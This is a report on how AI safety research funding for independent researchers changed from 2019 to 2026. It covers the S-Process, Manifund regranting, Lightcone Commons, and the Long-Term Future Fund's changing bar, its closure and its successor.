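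Lightspeed also gave $197,659 to the LTFF. Habryka had hoped for further rounds, but there is no record of a second one under the Lightspeed name.

### How the S-Process divides the money

Lightspeed used the S-Process, or simulation process, which the SFF had developed. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each project at every level of funding. These estimates determine the order in which any budget would be spent. Each funder decides how much money to entrust to each evaluator. A program then calculates which funders pay for which projects, and evaluators discuss the results and revise their judgments until the last meeting.

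Suppose Funder A has $300,000 and Funder B has $100,000, and each follows a different evaluator. Both evaluators rank an $80,000 stipend first. A's evaluator ranks a software library second, and B's ranks a research team second. The library and the team could each use $400,000.

| | Stipend | Library | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, acting alone | $80,000 | $220,000 | – |
| B, acting alone | $80,000 | – | $20,000 |
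| A, in the S-Process | $60,000 | $240,000 | – |
| B, in the S-Process | $20,000 | – | $80,000 |

If both funders acted alone, the researcher would receive $160,000, twice the amount needed. In the current version of the S-Process, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets, here three to one. A gets back $20,000 and B $60,000, and each refund goes to that funder's next choice. Lightspeed split shared costs equally, so A and B would each have paid $40,000. When refunds create new overlaps, the program repeats the calculation until almost nothing is left to refund.

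The library and the team each needed only one supporter. The SFF says it designed the system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. That suits independent researchers with unusual ideas, as did the LTFF's willingness to fund a project because one manager was enthusiastic about it.

However, the rule rewards funders who hide what they want. If B's evaluator left the stipend off the list, A would pay all $80,000 of it, the library would get $220,000 and the team would get $100,000. B's favourite would gain $20,000 at the expense of A's. Funders and evaluators can see most of one another's reasoning, which makes this harder to do unnoticed, but the calculation can't detect it.

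### Manifund's regranting

In regranting, one person, rather than a panel, decides on a grant. An applicant posts a public page with a plan and a budget, and any regrantor can offer money from their own allocation and explain the decision there. Others can add to the offer. Regrantors can also seek out projects, as Neel Nanda did when he asked the research organisation Forethought to apply.

By mid-2026, according to Manifund, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. The grants averaged about $15,000, less than half the LTFF's average, and many were far smaller. Ryan Kidd of MATS made 38 of the 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, none larger than $20,000. Some were for a few hundred dollars to send a researcher to a conference, an amount that would hardly justify a committee review.

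Money for larger projects went mostly to organisations. In the same fifteen months, regrantors gave out about $2.0 million, of which $765,000 went to Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research. Judging by project titles, technical safety projects by individuals and small groups received about $370,000, or 18% of the total. That figure includes living costs for people moving into the field, and some of the projects may belong to organisations.

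Money that regrantors intend for individuals can end up going to organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a regrantor, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, and commented that he had meant to use his budget for individuals working on scheming. He thought Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue, was worth supporting anyway. A regrantor can give a leftover budget to a well-known organisation in one payment, while finding a promising individual takes time.

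A few of the grants to individuals can be traced from payment to result. The July 2023 grants to Johnny Lin and Bloom led to Neuronpedia and SAELens, both after a change of plan, but these are the successes Manifund chose to advertise. Two later cases are more mixed. The 2025 grants for TransformerLens paid for work on a new version that a different maintainer finished. Kidd and Austin Chen gave $15,000 in April 2025 to Coordinal Research, which its founder closed the next year.

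Regrantors lost only small sums on failed projects, and they could see how projects were going before paying again. The successful grants were also too small to sustain a project for long. Lin soon asked for a hundred times his first grant to keep Neuronpedia going for a year, which no single regrantor's early grant could have covered. Regranting worked best here as initial funding that gave larger funders something to judge.

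The public pages also show the weaknesses of relying on one person's judgment. Regrantors often know the people they fund, and some include a note about conflicts of interest. Their judgments are also less independent than they look. Joel Becker, who gave Lyptus Research $150,000, wrote that his view of the group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Readers can take these disclosures into account, whereas the LTFF's votes and internal discussions mostly stayed private.

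### The Nonlinear Network, Foresight and OpenAI

The Nonlinear Network let applicants fill in one form, which donors who had joined the network could read before making their own decisions. It had no common budget, so any grants made through it would appear only in the records of separate donors. Habryka's newest platform also lets a researcher reach several funders at once, by importing applications from the LTFF, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai.

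The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, still makes grants for AI safety, but it now ties them to hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing at the hubs. Independent researchers lack all three, and several LTFF grantees said that a shared office helped them. But the program gives priority to people who will take an active part in person, which disadvantages anyone who can't move, such as the developer in southern Japan who left the field in 2020.

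OpenAI announced $10 million for the Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Individuals could apply alongside universities and nonprofits, but the smallest grants were $100,000, more than most independents had ever received. Neuronpedia is the clearest link between the program and the work described here, since OpenAI's Superalignment team became one of its funders. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, five months after the announcement.

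### Lightcone Commons

The SFF kept using the S-Process after Lightspeed ended, and in 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). In 2026 Habryka opened a version to any donor likely to give at least $50,000 in a round. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he forecast that funders would pay out $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hold another every three months. The funders included Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, who is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and several anonymous donors. The LTFF, which was closing, and the ARM Fund expected to contribute about $2 million each.

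Lightcone Commons also includes a form of regranting, in which a funder can give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately. For example, if a grantor pays a researcher $10,000 in September and the October round then awards the project $40,000, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to spend. Funders can also increase the budgets of grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly. Neither Manifund's early grants nor the LTFF's votes automatically gave people with good judgment more money to spend.

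Without such a grant, a researcher who applied on the last day of the first round might receive nothing until late December. Applications closed on 22 August, recommendations were due by 22 October, and funders then had two months to pay. That four-month wait is longer than the LTFF's average of about two months for a decision, although the LTFF's figure excludes payment time.

Unknown applicants to Lightcone Commons also risk having no one read their applications. SFF evaluators have to familiarise themselves with every application in a round, but Habryka dropped this requirement for Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators can recommend people who never applied. The LTFF at least assigned a manager to each application that passed a first look.

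Evaluators' pay may also discourage stipends. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice, which is $1,600 for an $80,000 stipend and $40,000 for a $2 million grant to an organisation. Assessing the organisation may take longer, but it is very unlikely to take 25 times as long. An evaluator trying to maximise fees will spend little time on individuals, unless a reputation for finding good ones attracts enough money to make up for the smaller fees.

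Lightcone Commons removes one obstacle the LTFF faced, the legal difficulty of paying individuals. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains that staff check whether a person's work counts as charitable and, if it does, arrange a sponsor to handle the grant. Some funders can also pay for work that isn't charitable.

The new channels changed how funders decide more than who decides, so the added funding does little for researchers whom nobody in the existing network knows. Tallinn paid for most of Lightspeed and is among the largest donors to Lightcone Commons. Habryka helped choose grantees for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), ran Lightspeed and now runs the new platform. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader of the LTFF's closing statement replied that the larger conflict was that many recipients would be friends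 or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants by mid-November 2026, according to its announcement, *The commons without the tragedy*. The next round should finish in January 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Habryka's $15 million to $25 million is a forecast, and similar earlier forecasts were too low. Lightspeed nearly doubled its planned $5 million, and the SFF's 2025 round far exceeded its own estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

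If individual alignment researchers received the same share as from Lightspeed, a round of the forecast size would give them $3 million to $5 million, more than the LTFF's table lists for eleven months of 2023–24. But the platform has a much wider range of funders and applicants, so that share could easily be lower. Most recipients will have received their money only at the end of 2026, and their research will take months longer to appear.

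## How funders' judgment of independent research changed, 2019 to 2026

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its April 2019 round, Alex Zhu gave nearly identical reasons for grants of $30,000 each to three theorists, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. He found their research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. All three did what he called deconfusion research, which tries to clear up basic concepts before anyone builds on them. Zhu left it to MIRI researchers to judge the quality of the results. He didn't discuss whether the three would do better work inside an organisation, which his colleagues were arguing about by the end of 2020.

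In the same round, Oliver Habryka doubted Alexander Turner's subject but backed him because of how he worked, relying on other researchers' endorsements. By 2023 Habryka had results to judge, and in Bergal and colleagues' report he wrote that he still disagreed with most of Turner's directions but thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best of recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in an approach he had thought fruitless, and Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that had shown him to be partly wrong. He regretted the formal presentation of the power-seeking theorems, which he thought had led people to overestimate them. Turner's work changed Habryka's mind, but Turner was a doctoral student for much of that time, so the case is weak evidence about independent researchers in general.

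The early grants to individuals drew two main criticisms. In December 2020 a forum user observed that few individuals seemed to have received a second or third grant, and worried that grantees would have to retreat to universities and established organisations. In 2023 the former manager who complained that money moved within existing social circles added that lack of time had made the fund more likely to support individuals, because a new organisation with a large budget takes longer to assess.

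### The disagreement of December 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers took questions on the EA Forum from 4 to 7 December 2020. Adam Gleave, answering one about repeat grants, said he thought it was hard to do great work independently. He was open to funding independent work, but wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He almost certainly wrote another answer too, which gave as a hunch that most independent researchers got less done than they would at an organisation, though many of them couldn't join one. He wanted someone to study the question, perhaps through case studies of major breakthroughs, but doubted the answer would be definitive.

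Some of his colleagues believed instead that independents tended to be more productive, and worried about bad incentives in universities and companies. Asya Bergal said she was excited about funding independent work partly because she agreed with a commenter that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so scarce that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability.

Gleave largely accepted this. He had seen AI doctoral programmes reject extremely talented people who would have got an offer a few years earlier, and he was glad to fund people who fell short of being hired but would probably get there in the next few years. Employers are rightly cautious about uncertain candidates, since firing people hurts morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A stipend lets such a person build a body of work first, at the funder's risk. On this argument, a grant succeeds when the grantee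 moves on to a job or a doctoral programme.

Gleave and the commenter disagreed mainly about people who stay independent for many years. Gleave thought organisations offered huge advantages in structure and mentoring, and if they were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. He said he might change his mind if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but independence still seemed much worse to him, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career. The commenter replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had worked without AI safety mentors, so the independents of 2020 already had more support than those founders had. The founders' example shows that people can succeed without such mentors, but it leaves out everyone who tried and founded nothing.

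Another manager seemed to take the more optimistic view further. Asked how to spend $1 billion, this manager proposed giving at least $10 million to each of the 20 people doing the best work, so that they could build a supporting staff around themselves. Perhaps another $100 million over ten years would expand LessWrong and the EA Forum and pay researchers who worked mainly there, with peer evaluation to hold them accountable. The manager called these random guesses. Both this manager and Gleave wanted independents to have more support, but Gleave expected it to come from existing organisations.

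### Independent research as a trap

In 2021 Gleave said that he applied a fairly high bar to long independent projects, and one reader concluded that the fund's managers were sceptical of independent researchers. Another manager said this did not describe their own view, and that they knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. But this manager also thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste their abilities and have a bad time. The manager expected great work to come out of it too, and so thought each grant needed careful consideration.

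The reader objected that a doctorate can waste a person's abilities for five to ten times as long, and that by paying doctoral students the fund implied that graduate school was the default path. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research and believed, without having counted, that the fund paid for far fewer degrees than independent projects. The manager also doubted that the risk grows in proportion to the degree's length, because many students leave when it doesn't suit them. The reader then suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times but wasn't sure.

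### The money and the bar

These opinions had little to do with how many independents got money over the next three years. In 2021 the managers expected to spend $3 million to $8 million, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and spending kept growing in 2022. The funding bar then rose twice, for different reasons.

| Period | Bar | Why it moved | Invented example that would clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | – | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into the theory of agents, after an earlier study grant with no substantial results |
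| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Less money for the whole field | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | The fund's own cash ran short | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| Spring 2024 | About 2.5 | Donations recovered | – |

The scores and examples for the first three periods come from the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants, whose examples blend real applications. In the same post, Linchuan Zhang described a common borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a strong university who wants to spend six to twelve months on a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. He thought the median application of this kind fell just above the bar before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards. The first rise, which would have excluded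 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, therefore hurt newcomers with mentors the most, and Gleave's bridge argument was meant to help such people.

The bar moved so much because the managers didn't save money from one year to the next. They spread donations over a few months, but otherwise lowered the bar when money came in and raised it when money ran short. They let donors decide how much the field should spend each year. This kept money from sitting unused, but it made an applicant's chances depend on the month they applied.

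In July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about a month's spending, and Bergal had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met its standard for funding. Habryka was also rethinking stipends, which the fund usually set at about 70% of industry pay. He had hoped this was enough to keep talented people from leaving for companies but too little to attract people who mainly wanted money without supervision. After FTX collapsed, he thought it plausible that the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talent.

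At the same time, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the fund with an offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Managers at both organisations wanted the fund to be more independent, and Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was stepping down as chair. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that donors shouldn't take the match as a strong endorsement. It was meant to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy.

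In a fundraising appeal, EA Funds (2023) said the LTFF wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, including $200,000 towards running costs. It expected $700,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Another $2 million from donors would close the gap, because about half of that money would still be matched.

The managers' comments from this period are the strongest evidence that the higher bar didn't reflect a lower opinion of applicants. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many MATS participants were applying to continue their research, though he had reservations about the fund and was unsure about its future. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund a third to a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed, far more than the fund could afford. At Lightspeed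 Grants, Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that met his usual standard but expected to pay out $5 million to $10 million.

By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. The funding bar peaked around that time and was back near its early-2023 level by spring 2024. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the acceptance rate, counting desk rejections, was 19.3% from May 2023 to March 2024, down from 37.4% in the previous period.

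### Interpretability and beginners

The bar for mechanistic interpretability rose separately. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and said they were still broadly optimistic about the subject. Other funders and employers now supported it, thanks in large part to recent advances, including some by LTFF grantees. The fund's money achieves less on a project that someone else would pay for than on a neglected subject, and the managers also hoped to encourage work on other approaches to safety.

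This was a judgment about how crowded the field was. But interpretability was the largest category of independent alignment work the fund paid for in 2023–24, so a stricter standard would affect independents more than most applicants. The grantees' success also made it harder for the next people in the field to get a stipend.

Zhang's view of beginners changed more. In late 2024 a manager, evidently Zhang, argued for keeping the Long-Term Future Fund going. He wrote that over the past year or two it had funded fewer early-career people, and more who were changing course mid-career or already had some training. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund. Newcomers could now take online courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, or join MATS, and employers were hiring people earlier and training them on the job. He also admitted that being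 a grantee was often a poor experience, and was optimistic that mentors and a structured organisation added a lot of value.

This is close to what Gleave argued four years earlier, though Zhang put more weight on the new alternatives than on any disappointment with past grantees. Gleave had left the fund by then, but Thomas Larsen had taken much the same view when he assessed Joseph Bloom's application in 2023.

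Zhang also had a newer reason for supporting experienced independents. In 2020 his colleagues had worried mostly about incentives in universities, but he now worried about AI companies. The companies' safety teams paid for a large share of technical safety research, and people who hoped to work for them might be less willing to criticise them. Outside researchers could say more freely that a company was acting irresponsibly, so an independent researcher might be worth funding even if they would write better papers at a company. Zhang offered no evidence on whether grantees actually criticise the companies more than other researchers do. He estimated that $1 million a year would pay for about ten years of one person's work, enough for five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independents, and called this the minimum viable scale.

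The fund's later examples suggest that the competition had also become stronger. Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes an applicant seeking $60,000 to continue six months of independent research on deception in language models. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150, yet the application was near the cutoff. Zhang's typical borderline applicant in 2023 had shown above-average competence but nothing exceptional. The managers based both fictional profiles on real cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. A reader also complained that the later list didn't say which projects had passed.

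### Larger funders in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy had far more money for technical safety than the LTFF, but little of it suited a person who needed $40,000. Zhang wrote that its AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. In early 2025 it opened a call for technical safety research, planning to give $40 million, and applicants could begin with a 300-word expression of interest. One reader, who expected the LTFF to do more good per dollar, asked why Open Philanthropy didn't give it more. The LTFF had recently emailed supporters that it was short of money. Money for small stipends was still short after the shortage in the field as a whole had ended.

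Coefficient Giving has made more than 570 grants under its programme on advanced AI, according to *Navigating Transformative AI*, but that total doesn't show how many went to individuals. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, did fund some, including Robert Huben during the work on sparse autoencoders, so it had no general objection to supporting people outside organisations.

OpenAI also funded work outside the companies. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund totals more than £27 million and pays for work in fields from cryptography to economics. OpenAI's reasons resemble those of the LTFF's managers. It says companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and outsiders should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's methods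 stopped working. OpenAI has no role in choosing the projects, and its money lets the institute fund more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed.

In this announcement, "independent" means outside the leading AI companies, so universities and nonprofits count. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's figures, the low end is about $67,000, twice the LTFF's median award for independent alignment work. The programme might suit someone working alone on theory well if they could manage a project of that size, but it would not suit a beginner who wanted a few months' living costs.

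### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, announced its closure on 11 August 2026. Closing it had been seriously discussed by January 2022, when other organisations were expected to take over its work. Many of their projects never got going, but by 2026 other funders were running large programmes.

His explanation in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing statement was mostly about staffing and legal issues. He and the other managers had work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. He also thought the hardest part of spending the billions expected from AI companies' employees would be noticing important ideas that others had missed and acting on them quickly, and that more hours evaluating applications wouldn't solve this. He favored part-time managers because he thought people learned this skill by working in the field.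 Bergal had been less convinced. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, she doubted that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking.

Parikh had limited which grants he would consider because some, including grants to individuals, could create legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it.

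None of these reasons is that independent researchers had produced too little. Parikh also wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. He planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor. This plan meant the managers didn't have to lower their standards much to spend the money.

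### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened the same day, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time, and Parikh advises him. Lundin was hiring a full-time grantmaker to spend more than 80% of their time assessing grants. This is close to what the former LTFF manager had recommended in 2023, and the opposite of Parikh's preference for part-time grantmakers who mostly do other work.

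In the launch post for EA Funds, Lundin argues that the field is short of organisations. Fellowships, courses and study grants already help people enter it, but there is much less help for founders. Lundin cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving, and only organisations that can hire people could absorb that much. This reverses the emphasis of the LTFF's early grants, which often went to individuals because there were too few jobs for them. The money may not arrive on schedule, though. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of funding to two stock market listings.

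Individuals can still apply. EA Funds gives $10,000 to $150,000 as the typical grant range for its *Transformative AI Fund*, which covers almost every stipend the LTFF paid. Lundin also repeats an old argument for small, quick grants, which is that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job where they might do less good. EA Funds and the charity are working on simpler procedures for grants to individuals.

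The emphasis on founders may still affect who gets money. Someone testing an idea for an organisation is building something that can absorb a larger grant later, while a researcher who spends a year alone on a theory is not. Lundin's seed money, about $1 million, would pay for roughly ten years of one person's work at Zhang's rate, and the fund must divide it among technical research, policy, forecasting and new organisations. The fund doesn't appear to have published its first quarterly report by early October.
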